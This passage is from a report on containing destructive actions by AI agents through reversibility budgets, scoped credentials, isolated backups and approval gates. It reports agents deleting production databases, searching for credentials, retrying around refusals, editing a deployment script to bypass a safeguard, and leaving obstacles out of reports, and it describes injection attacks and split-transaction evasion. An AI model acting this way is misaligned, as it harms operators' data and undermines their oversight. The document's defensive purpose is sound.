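| Automatic braking | Stop upgrading rack switches if recent upgrades broke some | Stop changing prices if an engineer has just reversed a change |

The 1% rule would have stopped the script almost at once, even though nobody had foreseen the bug. A policy check that allowed only retired machines to be decommissioned would probably have failed, because it would have read the same wrong data as the script. Rate limits are useful against unfamiliar mistakes because setting them requires knowing only how many requests a sensible task could need, not why a particular request is wrong.

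The service can also be wrong, so Google tests whether requests still lead to the right constraints, rolls out configuration changes slowly, and has an emergency button. Perot and Schulman report that SRSly has prevented many outages, but they give no count and don't say how often it blocked legitimate work.

### Building a budget for agents

The booking service can build a reversibility budget from the same parts. It first has to decide what to count. Counting what each tool call affects, such as rows, files, gigabytes, servers or recipients, is more useful than counting the calls themselves, since one call can delete one row or a million. The gate can often find this number before the call runs by counting the rows that match a database command or by reading Terraform's plan. Many companies already cap what an agent may spend on calls to its model, but such a cap hardly limits damage, because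 a delete command is only a few words long.

Each allowance applies to a group of similar resources for a set period, and all agents share it. Percentages work for Google's large groups, but 1% of six web servers is less than one server, so a small company needs absolute numbers. The amounts below are invented.

| Resource group | Allowed without new approval | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging logs | 50 GB permanently deleted | Day |
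| Web servers | 3 replaced, one at a time | Day |
| Room prices | 200 rows changed, with the old values logged | Hour |
| Draft contracts | 20 overwritten, with the old versions kept | Day |
| Emails to individual guests | 30 sent | Day |
| Signed contracts, customer database, encryption key and backups | None changed or deleted | Always |

The budget covers some R1 actions, such as overwriting a draft, because restoring thousands of files takes time even when they can be restored exactly. It also allows some small R4 actions where a mistake is tolerable, such as emailing one guest a check-in time.

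The gate has to reserve an action's share of the budget before the action runs. Suppose 10 GB of the allowance for deleting logs is left and two agents each want to delete 10 GB. If both check the balance before either has deleted anything, both go ahead. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design avoids this by checking and reserving in one indivisible step. The software checks the accounts of the agent, its workflow and the whole organisation, and either reserves the amount in all three or refuses the action. It makes the reservation final after the action has run and cancels it if the action never happened. If the connection drops and nobody knows whether the action ran, the reservation should stay until somebody has checked.

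The allowance is restored over time, preferably through a rolling limit that counts the previous 24 hours. If the daily log allowance instead reset at midnight, an agent could delete 50 GB at 23:59 and another 50 GB two minutes later. A successful undo could also return part of the allowance, provided that a program outside the agent has confirmed the result. Doing this automatically every time would be unwise because it could hide a recurring problem. If an agent wrongly changes the same prices ten times and restores them each time, automatic braking is a better response than a full refund.

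When the allowance for a group runs out, the agent can still read data and work on other groups, but further changes to that group must wait until time passes or a person approves them. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design, an approval creates an exception that the software records and counts separately, leaving the limit unchanged. The company can then see how much risk its staff chose to accept. If they grant the same exception every day, the limit is probably too low.

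### Published proposals and how well tested they are

There are only a few proposals for agent action budgets, and the evidence for them comes mainly from simulations. *The Controllability Trap*, the framework for military agents, also includes an "irreversibility budget", which adds up the effects of an agent's actions and requires a person to authorise more when the total reaches a cap. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler consider simple addition suitable for a few closely supervised agents but not for a large fleet whose losses may be connected. Waghmare and Sufi's pre-approved budget for compensable actions is only a suggestion.

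The software package *irredux* rations human review rather than agents' actions. It sends actions to a person based on how hard they are to undo, while other tools use a general risk score. When its developer tried both methods on 119 simulated steps, the reversibility method needed 18 human reviews instead of 26, and the expected loss was about 26% lower. But the developer assumed the error rates of the models and reviewers, so these savings are calculated, not measured. Of the 119 steps, 3 were irreversible and 14 were unknown. The package's page adds these together to claim that 14.3% of agent traffic can't be taken back, which is too strong because some of the unknown steps may be reversible.

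The most detailed test is Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation of 50 purchasing agents, each of which could place orders of up to $50,000. The simulated company tolerated a loss of $250,000 per period. At one point, a price alert gave every agent a reason to buy at once.

On average, the company could recover 75% of an order's value and lost the other 25%. Each order nevertheless counted against the budget at 52% of its value, because the loss was no higher than that in 95% of cases. A $50,000 order therefore used $26,000 of the budget, which had room for only nine such orders.

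| Simulated test | Loss with separate limits for each agent | Loss with the shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 agents | Within the tolerated loss | About 0.48 times the tolerated loss |
| 50 agents | 2.4 times | 0.48 times |
| 200 agents | 9.7 times | About 0.48 times |
| 1,000 agents | 48 times | About 0.48 times |

With 50 agents and separate limits, the loss exceeded the tolerated amount in all 300 runs. With the shared budget, it never did, partly by construction, since software that correctly adds up the charges and stops at the limit will stay near it. The simulation is more informative about wrong charges. When the charges were half the correct amount, the loss exceeded the limit in 32% of runs without any warning. When they were four times too high, the agents completed only 5% of the value of their proposed orders. It is safer to start with charges that are too high, because a company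 would quickly notice that work had stopped.

The simulation also compared the budget with a circuit breaker, which stops all agents once the observed loss reaches the limit. The breaker kept the loss to 1.03 times the tolerated amount when it detected losses instantly, but a detection delay of 50 time steps (out of 1,000) raised the loss to 2.2 times that amount. Google's automatic braking has the same weakness if used alone, because it reacts to damage that has already happened.

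Nobody has yet reported results from running such a budget on a company's live infrastructure. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler call their work a feasibility study, and they simulated only purchases, where losses can be measured in dollars. They suggest separate accounts for losses that don't share a unit, such as money, lost data and downtime, but did not test this. The booking service's separate allowances are a simple version of the idea.

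### How many actions to allow

One way to set the numbers is to use an error budget. Suppose the booking service aims to be available 99.9% of the time. That allows 43.2 minutes of outage in thirty days (0.1% of 43,200 minutes). Assume, for illustration, that 1% of an agent's restorable actions are wrong and that each mistake takes the site offline for an hour. Each action then causes 0.6 minutes of outage on average (1% of 60), so 72 actions would use up the allowance.

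Downtime would vary widely from month to month around this average. The chance of getting through 72 actions without a mistake is 0.99⁷², or about 48%. In the other 52% of months, at least one mistake would take the site offline for an hour, which exceeds the allowance. If a restore took five minutes instead, 864 actions would use up the allowance on average, through eight or nine short outages. Cutting the restore time therefore allows more actions and makes total downtime more predictable, because each mistake uses a smaller share of the allowance.

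For irreversible actions, the average is the wrong tool. If each action has the same independent chance *p* of being wrong, the chance of at least one loss in *n* actions is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 0.1% of irreversible actions are wrong and agents take 300 a month, they cause an average of 0.3 permanent losses a month. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such loss is 26% in a month and about 97% over a year.

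A company can instead choose the chance of loss it will accept and calculate how many actions that allows. At the same 0.1% error rate, a 1% chance of a loss per month allows 10 actions. If the error rate is really 1%, it allows one action, and if the rate is 0.01%, it allows about 100. The acceptable chance also depends on what could be lost. For old debugging logs, 26% a month may be fine. For the customer database, even 1% a month is high because it adds up to more than 11% in a year, so an allowance of zero is easier to defend.

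### Measured rates of destructive actions

The result depends heavily on *p*, so a measured rate would be better than the assumed 0.1%. AI laboratories publish some relevant rates in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in simulated workplace apps. The tasks were deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, but each had a safe solution. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 0.0%. When OpenAI added its usual instructions about asking the user before consequential actions, both models' rates were 0.0%.

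The same card reports a test closer to everyday work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had each model produce the next turn, and used another model to simulate the results of tool calls. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73.

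The last column below shows what the formula would give if each rate applied to 300 irreversible actions. These results are for comparison and are not forecasts.

| Source of the rate | Rate | Chance of at least one event in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption used above | 0.1% per action | 26% |
| Serious flags, GPT-6 Astra | 0.063% per task | 17% |
| Serious flags, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.135% per task | 33% |
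| Destructive actions in difficult workplace tests, GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.9% | Over 99.9% |

The flag rates are close to the assumed 0.1%, but largely by coincidence. They count all serious misbehaviour, while the budget depends only on the rate of wrong destructive actions, which would be lower. They also cover all tasks, most of which probably involve no irreversible action. The rate among tasks that do could be much higher. None of the four flagged cases that OpenAI describes in detail is a deletion. In one, Astra took a secret from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages. Astra was flagged for searching for credentials more often than the older model, which is worrying because the PocketOS deletion began with such a search.

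A model that scores 0.0% by making no mistakes in 500 tests could still have a true error rate as high as 0.6% (at the usual 95% confidence level). Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a mistake. The models also sometimes recognise a test. OpenAI found signs of this in the written reasoning of 9.6% of Astra's simulated coding runs, compared with 0.76% of the original runs. In tasks where neither model's reasoning contained such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to come only from recognising tests, although a model can recognise one without writing it down.

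Anthropic's figures vary widely with the method. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a failure rate of 0.8% in one test of destructive actions, down from 25.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. In another test, where the testers had written part of the model's output in advance, Mythos Preview was destructive in 18–25% of cases. For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that certain kinds of overreach occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single output from the model, so if a task takes 50 completions, a rate of 0.01% per completion could mean up to 0.5% per task.

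The question still matters for newer models. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

None of these numbers can be used directly as *p* for the booking service. They are useful for comparing models tested in the same way, but the rate for one model can differ by a factor of twenty between two tests. The company could start with 1%, record every irreversible request that a person refuses or later regrets, and raise the allowance as it gathers evidence from its own systems.

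### Mistakes that happen together

The formula treats mistakes as independent, but agents that use the same model, instructions or faulty list may well make the same mistake at the same time.

Suppose 300 deletions come in three batches of 100, and each batch is either entirely right or entirely wrong. With the same 0.1% error rate, the chance of any loss in the month falls from 26% to 0.3%, but each loss destroys 100 resources. The average is 0.3 lost resources in both cases, so neither the average nor the chance of a loss fully describes the danger.

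Mohammadi and Bindschaedler looked for such patterns in 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests of agents. When testers hid one malicious instruction in a shared resource, it led to the same outside effect in an average of 84% of the runs, even though the agents had different tasks. Ordinary mistakes may be less connected than responses to an attack, but the accident with Google's load balancers shows that one wrong piece of data can be enough to cause connected mistakes.

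The main safeguard is a limit shared by all agents, because it caps the loss in each period whatever the cause. Suppose a list wrongly marks 100 volumes for deletion. If the agents may delete only five volumes a day between them, they will stop after five, and someone will have until the next day to notice the error. If each of 20 agents had its own allowance of five, they could delete all 100 on the first day.

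Recovery can also fail for many resources at once, and a shared limit doesn't protect against this unless the charges account for it. When the price alert in the purchasing simulation reduced the recoverable share of each order from 75% to 25%, the loss exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, while the account still appeared to be within budget. Raising the charges after detecting the problem helped only if detection was almost immediate. In infrastructure, the same problem might arise if an agent deleted forty databases whose backups were all in one failed region, or which only one engineer knew how to restore. The charge should therefore reflect how many resources the company could restore together rather than how easily it could restore one.

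### One call that destroys everything

A limit of one deleted volume a day would have allowed the PocketOS deletion, since the agent deleted only one. Rate limits protect large groups of similar resources but do little for a resource the company has only one of, so the booking service's database and encryption key have an allowance of zero.

The gate also needs to measure a call by everything it could remove, so deleting a project counts as deleting all the databases, volumes and backups inside it. If the gate can't work out the effect, the safest choice is to assume the call uses as much of the budget as it could. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design does this for any action it can't identify, which usually means the agent has to ask for permission.

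Google's book on running large services describes an accident that shows how such a measurement can fail. Engineers had set up a storage cluster holding several petabytes so that it didn't use the first disk in each machine, which made it faster. A year later, another program treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine held no data. It wiped the machines, and all the data in the cluster disappeared at once. A budget measured in gigabytes might have failed to stop this, because it could have recorded every machine as empty and counted the wipe as deleting nothing. A limit on the number of machines, such as "at most 1% an hour", would have worked better because it doesn't depend on knowing what the disks contain. Google lost no data in the end because it had several live copies elsewhere, so the limit should always be used alongside recoverable copies.

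### Splitting work to fit the limit

An agent that may delete 50 GB per call can delete 500 GB in ten calls. It can do this without intending to evade the limit, because splitting the work into batches is a normal response to a "request too large" error. Limits on single calls therefore achieve little without a limit on the total.

In one of Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's tests, attackers split a $1.5 million transfer into orders small enough to pass each agent's limit. All of it went through when the agents had separate limits, but only $459,000 did under the shared budget, however finely the attackers split it. Also capping each agent at 5% of the budget reduced this to $200,000.

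Splitting work over time is harder to stop. An agent that deletes 50 GB of logs every day can stay within its daily allowance and still remove 1,500 GB in a month. When the simulated attackers spread their orders over three periods, 72% of the value went through. A single longer-term cap did not solve the problem, because it either blocked everything or changed nothing, depending on its size. For data, the retention window offers another defence. If deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days, somebody who reviews the total deleted every week will notice a slow loss while most of it is still reversible.

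Agents may also look for a way around a refusal. OpenAI tested this with tasks that began just after a second model had refused an action and told the agent not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In other tasks, where the obstacle was part of the environment, such as an "access denied" error, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another route in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The tasks differed, so the wording of the refusal may not explain the lower rates after an explicit refusal, but it is easy to have the gate's message state that the limit is deliberate and that the agent should stop and report.

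The budget needs enforcement as well as a clear message. In one of the flagged coding tasks, a safeguard allowed deployments only from the main version of the code. Astra added an exception to the deployment script and then tried to deploy. The budget's settings and records must therefore be kept where the agent can't write. The provider or a program in front of it should also refuse any change that the gate hasn't approved. Google appears to do this with certificates that SRSly issues for approved actions and the affected system can check.

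### Urgent repairs and expiring overrides

Limits can also make an outage worse. Suppose the booking service's log disk fills up at 2 a.m. and the website stops. The agent finds 400 GB of old logs that it could safely delete, but its allowance is 50 GB a day. Deleting them all would take eight days, which is too long to wait.

Perot and Schulman's answer is a temporary override, which lets an authorised person force SRSly to approve or reject certain requests, switch off one constraint or change its numbers. Each override applies to particular entities, intents or both, and ends automatically after no more than a set maximum time. Google might use one to install an urgent security fix faster than usual. In the full-disk example, the on-call engineer could allow the agent to delete 400 GB from the log volume within the next hour. The limits on the database and the backups would stay the same,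 and the old log limit would return automatically when the hour ended.

Overrides can also make the rules stricter. Google's example is preventing extra disruption during a demonstration. Similarly, the booking service could block server replacements on its busiest weekend.

In *Lessons learned from two decades of Site Reliability Engineering*, Google concludes from a fifteen-minute global outage of YouTube in 2016 that the riskiness of a repair should match the severity of the outage. The same rule can guide how far an override should go. If a full log disk has taken the website down, that justifies deleting old logs but not letting an agent delete and recreate the customer database, which could turn an hour offline into permanent data loss.

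In the purchasing simulation, a budget equal to the tolerated loss let through all routine orders before the price alert but only 14% of the orders after it. Once the budget was used up, ordinary orders had to wait as well. Letting a person approve up to 50 exceptions per period restored 93% of the later work and added $75,000 of recorded risk. With a separate budget for each workflow, 89% of one workflow's orders went through when another misbehaved, up from 48%.

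The company should also limit the number and size of exceptions, because a tired engineer who gets fifty requests from an agent at 2 a.m. may approve them all. If the gate fails, the agent should lose its ability to make destructive changes until the gate works again. Engineers should keep a separate, recorded way to make urgent repairs themselves.

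## Permissions, approvals and the conditions for giving an agent access

A reversibility budget limits an agent only if the agent can't bypass the gate that enforces it, and a backup helps only if the agent can't delete it. Both conditions depend on which credentials the agent holds or can find.

### Token scope and lifetime

Railway offers four kinds of credential, which Abdelwahab lists from broadest to narrowest. The last column applies each one to the PocketOS deletion.

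| Credential | What it reaches | What the PocketOS agent could have done with it |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything in the user's account, across all workspaces | Delete the production volume, as it did |
| Workspace token | One workspace | Delete the volume, if production was in that workspace |
| Project token | One project, or one environment within it | Nothing to production, if the token covered only staging |
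| OAuth login | Whatever the user grants to an outside app | Only what those permissions allowed |

As Abdelwahab describes them, the three tokens differ in where they work, not in which operations they allow. Crane had created his token to manage web domains. His customers' domains presumably belonged to the production environment, so even the narrowest token for that job might have been able to delete the production volume. A company in that position can keep the token off any machine that an agent uses, or route API requests through a small program that accepts only those for domains.

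Expiry helps with forgotten tokens. If Crane's token had expired an hour after he made it, it would have been useless by the time the agent found it. With Railway's MCP server, the user logs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent may reach. The tokens are short-lived, and none are stored on disk. An agent that also has a shell can still find an older token in a file and call the API directly, so Abdelwahab's claim that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. Expiry also doesn't prevent mistakes while a token is valid, and the PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds.

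*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends just-in-time credentials for high-impact operations, which means a system issues credentials only when an agent needs them. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote the guidance together. At the booking service, the gate could issue a token after an engineer approves, and the agent could use it to replace one named web server within the next ten minutes. The agent would have no token for replacing servers during the rest of the day.

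### Separate accounts for production and backups

If staging and production are in separate cloud accounts, an agent that mistakes a production volume for a staging one and tries to act on it with a staging token gets an error. Putting the word "staging" in a resource's name does not block such a request.

Backups need an account of their own, and no agent's credentials should include the right to delete them. The booking service could arrange this as follows:

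1. A backup program runs in the backup account. It has permission to read the production database and to write new copies, but not to delete or overwrite old ones.
2. Nobody grants the production account any permissions in the backup account.
3. A rule in the backup account removes copies when their retention window ends.
4. Two named engineers can restore copies or change that rule. They keep their credentials off the machines that agents use.

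An agent with full administrator rights in production could not then change or delete the existing copies, but it could still stop new ones from arriving by removing the backup program's permission to read the database. An alert on the age of the newest copy would reveal this. The agent could also delete the production encryption key, which would make the copies unreadable if they depend on it, so they need a separate key in the backup account.

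### Zero touch production

Google applies a stricter practice, called zero touch production, to its own engineers. They change live systems through automation, through software that checks the change first, or through an emergency route that leaves a record, rather than by typing commands directly. One such check is SRSly, a service that Google's automation queries before retiring a machine.

Under this arrangement, the booking service's agent would have no credentials for changing production. It would send a request such as "replace web server 3" to a tool that has them. The tool would check the action's class, the remaining budget and the age of the newest copy before acting.

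The agent could then request only the operations that an engineer had built into the tool. This is a strong protection, but someone has to write and maintain each operation, and a small team may be tempted to add a general one that runs any command, which would remove the protection.

Prisma, whose software emptied the Supabase database described earlier, plans something similar for databases it hosts. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes a Migration Runner that would change a database on the agent's behalf. It could first test the migration on a copy of the production database, and it would take a backup right before running it for real. The agent would hold a token for Prisma's API instead of the database's password. A customer would still need to check what else that token can do, because the PocketOS agent also used an API token.

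### Tools that refuse destructive commands from agents

Some tools now treat agents differently from people. Since version 6.15, Prisma has blocked its most destructive commands when it detects an agent running them, unless a person explicitly consents. Ordinary warnings had worked badly, partly because the error messages named the option that skips the warning, and an agent trying to finish its task could add it. In one case that Madden cites, a request to change a single field in a database's structure ended with 87 tables deleted.

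Such a refusal works only if the tool detects both the agent and the danger. The command that emptied the Supabase database was supposed to make a comparison. Madden acknowledges that refusals aren't enough, and Prisma 8 removes the reset command and the shadow database. When an update would destroy data, the software lists the operations responsible, and the user's approval covers only those operations.

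Prisma 8 also records which version of the database's structure a migration starts from, and will not run it on a database at any other version. According to Madden, this stops a migration sent to the wrong database. The check would fail to stop it if the test and production databases were at the same version, which is common just before a migration. Madden also concedes that no tool can stop a program that has a database's credentials from connecting to it directly.

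Guardrail failures were a factor in about half of the 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, so refusals should supplement limited credentials.

### Staged changes and plan review

Railway's dashboard stages a user's edits and shows them as a list of differences. The edits take effect only when the user deploys them, and the user can discard individual edits first. Railway's own agent puts all its destructive operations through this review. The PocketOS agent bypassed it by calling the API, so staging protects a company only if the agent's credentials let it propose changes but not deploy them.

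A reviewer of a staged list makes one decision about the whole change. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) calls this plan-level approval and contrasts it with step-by-step prompts. Users seem to review plans more carefully. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its requests to run single actions. This difference doesn't prove that they find more mistakes in plans, since they may reject a safe plan because they want something else.

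The approval must also cover exactly what runs. Grigorev agreed to "terraform destroy" while mistaken about which resources it covered. Terraform can save a plan to a file and later carry out only that plan, and it rejects the file if the recorded state has changed since the plan was saved. A saved plan would have listed the production database among the resources to destroy, although Grigorev would still have had to read it.

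### What an approver needs to see

Suppose the booking service's agent asks to delete the volume that holds the guesthouses' invoices, because no program has used it for a month. A prompt that shows only the command and the volume's identifier gives the engineer almost nothing to judge. A useful request would look like this:

| Field | What the engineer sees |
|---|---|
| Resource | Volume "invoices", 40 GB, production account |
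| Action | Delete, together with its 14 snapshots |
| Class | R3, hard to recover |
| Surviving copy | Backup account, 5 hours old |
| Restore time | 35 minutes in the last test, on 12 November |
| Possible loss | Anything written in the last 5 hours |

The gate should get these facts from the cloud provider and the backup account, never from the agent. A request written by the PocketOS agent would have repeated its guess that the deletion affected only staging. If Crane had received a request that named the production volume and a three-month-old surviving copy, he would surely have refused it.

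*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, also suggests showing recoverability in the permission prompt. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises companies to keep approval requests short and state the risk clearly. For high-risk actions, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) suggests requiring approvers to write down a reason before deciding. Writing the reason takes a minute, which is acceptable when the action affects a database but excessive for a draft contract.

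### How often a class-based gate asks

An approval gate that distinguishes reversible actions from irreversible ones might interrupt people less often. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on 2,158 recorded runs from two public agent benchmarks. AgentDojo hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads, and τ²-bench simulates customer service. All the runs came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

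Waghmare and Sufi compared their gate with simpler rules by working out, for every recorded call, whether each would have required a person's approval. Their gate requires approval for actions in R2 and above and for calls that could leak data the agent has read.

| Gate | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Attack actions it would have asked about, of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks only about high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
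| Asks before every change | 1,895 | 18 |
| Class-based gate | 1,904 | 29 |
| Class-based gate that treats web reads as ordinary reads | 1,891 | 18 |

The class-based gate did not reduce interruptions. Over 1,209 runs, it produced nine more requests than the rule requiring one before every change. Both averaged about 1.6 requests per run, and their counts were the same in 1,196 runs.

One likely reason is that few of the recorded changes were restorable. Waghmare and Sufi also simulated saving a copy before the agent added text to a file. This moved 15 of 59 such edits into R1, but only one of them was in a harmless run, so it avoided only one approval request in those runs. A company can't expect labels to reduce the number of approval requests until it makes its agents' most frequent actions restorable, for example by keeping old versions of draft contracts.

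The class-based gate covered 11 more attack actions than the simple rule, but only because it treats opening a web page as a possible way of sending data out. An agent can leak data by requesting a web address that contains it. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web reads as ordinary reads, the gate covered 18 of the 29 actions, the same as the simple rule. They could link only 29 of the 47 successful attacks to a particular action, so the comparison leaves out the rest.

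The replay also had nobody to answer the approval requests. It shows when a gate would have required approval but not whether a person would have refused, and an attack fails only if the person refuses.

### Approval fatigue

To test how often people refuse dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If people had rejected the 29 requests in the replay at the overall 13.6% rate, they would have stopped about four of the attacks.

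Anthropic compared the testers with its "auto mode", in which an automated classifier, instead of a person, permits or blocks each action. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943, less than one percentage point more.

Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and the testers had little at stake because the projects weren't theirs. An engineer who gets two requests a week about a database she looks after would probably do much better than the testers did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production. The classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands, so it can't replace backups either.

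Reviewers also become more lenient in ordinary work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and inline comments per review fell by 22% from their earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same repositories did not rise. The agents' code may have improved over those months, which would justify some of the change, but the study did not measure its quality directly.

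Writing rules in advance could reduce the number of prompts, but only if the rules determine whether an action can go ahead. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected each action individually, another had a model review the actions, and a third wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

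The group with standing rules saw fewer prompts than the group that reviewed each action (an average of 10.9 instead of 18), but its rate of blocking unwanted actions was 20 percentage points lower. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, participants had approved 133 when asked. Engineers may behave differently, but the result is a good reason to use "never" for a company's most valuable resources and to keep "ask" for the few cases where a person will have time to think.

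### The booking service's access rule

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, suggests a similar division of actions into those that go ahead automatically, those that need approval and those that are never allowed. The company can write this division down on one page for its booking service. It accepts losing at most one hour of reservations. The dates, times and limits below are invented.

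The page begins with conditions that apply everywhere:

- The agent may read logs and server settings. It requests every change through the gate, which issues a token for one operation that expires after ten minutes.
- No agent credential can delete or overwrite a backup, shorten its retention window or edit this rule.
- The gate refuses any action that the table doesn't list. If the gate or its log fails, the agent can only read.
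- A restore test expires after 90 days. An expired or failed test suspends access to that resource until somebody repeats it successfully.

| Resource and action | Class | Required protection | Last tested restore | Allowance without approval | Approver | Other events that suspend access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer database: delete | R3 | Deletion protection; copy in the backup account | 12 Nov: 2 h 20 min | None | Head of engineering | Newest copy is over an hour old |
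| Customer database: change room prices | R2 | Log of old and new values | 12 Nov: 40 rows in 3 min | 200 rows an hour | On-call engineer | An engineer reverses a change |
| Document bucket: overwrite a contract | R1 | Old versions kept for 30 days | 19 Nov: 1 min | 20 drafts a day; no signed contracts | On-call engineer | Somebody shortens the 30 days |
| Terraform state: restore an older version | R1 | Versioned storage | 19 Nov: 4 min | 1 a day | On-call engineer | State no longer matches the real servers |
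| DNS: change the main record | R3 | Saved copy of the current value | 3 Nov: 12 min | None | On-call engineer | Saved value differs from the live one |
| Encryption key: schedule deletion | R3 | 30-day wait; alarm if anything tries to use the key | 3 Nov: cancelled deletion of a test key | None | Head of engineering and one director | Somebody turns off the alarm |
| Email: send to guests | R4 | Ten-minute outbox | No restore possible; stopped a test message on 3 Nov | 30 single messages a day; no mass mail | Head of customer service | A guest reports a wrong message |

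Room prices are R2 because a guest may book at the wrong price before the agent restores the old one. The email allowance is a deliberate exception to Waghmare and Sufi's suggestion that agents never perform R4 actions alone.

The last column makes access depend on the state of the backups. Suppose the backup program stops working at 03:00. By 04:00 the newest copy of the customer database is more than an hour old, and the gate stops accepting requests to delete the database. The agent can still overwrite drafts, which have their own protection. When an engineer repairs the backup program and a new copy arrives, the gate accepts requests again.

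The company also needs to check that its approvers are paying attention. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, because very few rejections or very fast answers may mean they are approving by habit. But a low rejection rate may also mean that the agent makes few bad requests. The booking service could get clearer evidence by copying Anthropic's experiment and sending approvers, once a month, an obviously dangerous request that the gate will never carry out.

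### How official guidance treats recovery

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, written by six agencies, advises organisations to assess actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records. System designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. The guidance also advises holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The booking service's rule is consistent with all of this advice, but it should include a row for audit logs.

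The agencies tell organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", but their guidance doesn't mention backups or restore tests. It calls for rollback to known-good agent behaviour and for tested plans to recover from a compromised agent. An organisation could follow those recommendations and still discover, as Grigorev did, that deleting a database also deletes its snapshots. The booking service's columns for protection and tested restores would cover what the guidance leaves out.

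IMDA treats reversibility as one of several factors that determine how much harm an agent could do. It names permanently deleting data, sending messages and making payments as irreversible actions that should require approval. It also advises that an agent should never have more authority than the person who authorises it. This is a weak limit if that person is an administrator, as developers who run coding assistants often are.

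The framework includes a case study in which Dayos, a company that automates office software, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, by whether someone could undo the action, and by whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Dayos's requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60%: low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, status questions | Act without an engineer; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
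| 30%: moderate severity, partly reversible | Correcting a link between two systems | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10%: high severity, hard to reverse | Production deployments, permission changes | Nothing |

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, bases how closely to monitor an agent on the stakes, on reversibility and on what the agent's design allows it to do. Its paper *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* includes deleting or overwriting data among its examples of irreversible actions. But the booking service's rule treats overwriting a draft as R1, because the bucket keeps the old version and an engineer has tested the restore. A company that hasn't checked either of those things is safer assuming that an overwrite can't be undone.

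### The case for denying production access

The simplest rule would be to give agents no way to change production. Dayos does this for its riskiest requests, and the six agencies go further, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent without access to a database can't delete it, even through a misunderstanding. The rule also doesn't depend on approvers being alert or labels being correct, and it is far easier to check than a seven-column table.

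A ban on agents in production works only if it covers every credential they can reach. The PocketOS agent affected production even though its task did not involve it. A company that imposes a ban therefore still has to search the agents' machines for old tokens and give agents separate accounts.

Denying agents access leaves the work to people, who make destructive mistakes too, as GitLab's engineer did in 2017. Backups and restore tests are therefore necessary with or without agents. A complete ban would also stop an agent from clearing a full log disk at night, so the website would stay offline until an engineer woke up.

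Strict rules can also lead people to switch protections off. One Cursor user in the study by Zhong and colleagues disabled delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. A developer who finds the official route too slow may paste an administrator's token into the agent's settings without anyone else knowing.

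These objections are strongest for small, frequent changes that engineers can easily reverse. They are much weaker for the customer database, the encryption key and the backups. An agent rarely has a good reason to delete these, so the booking service could reasonably replace "ask" with "never" for them. If a company can't fill in the "last tested restore" column for any other resource, it should deny changes to that resource until somebody has restored it once.
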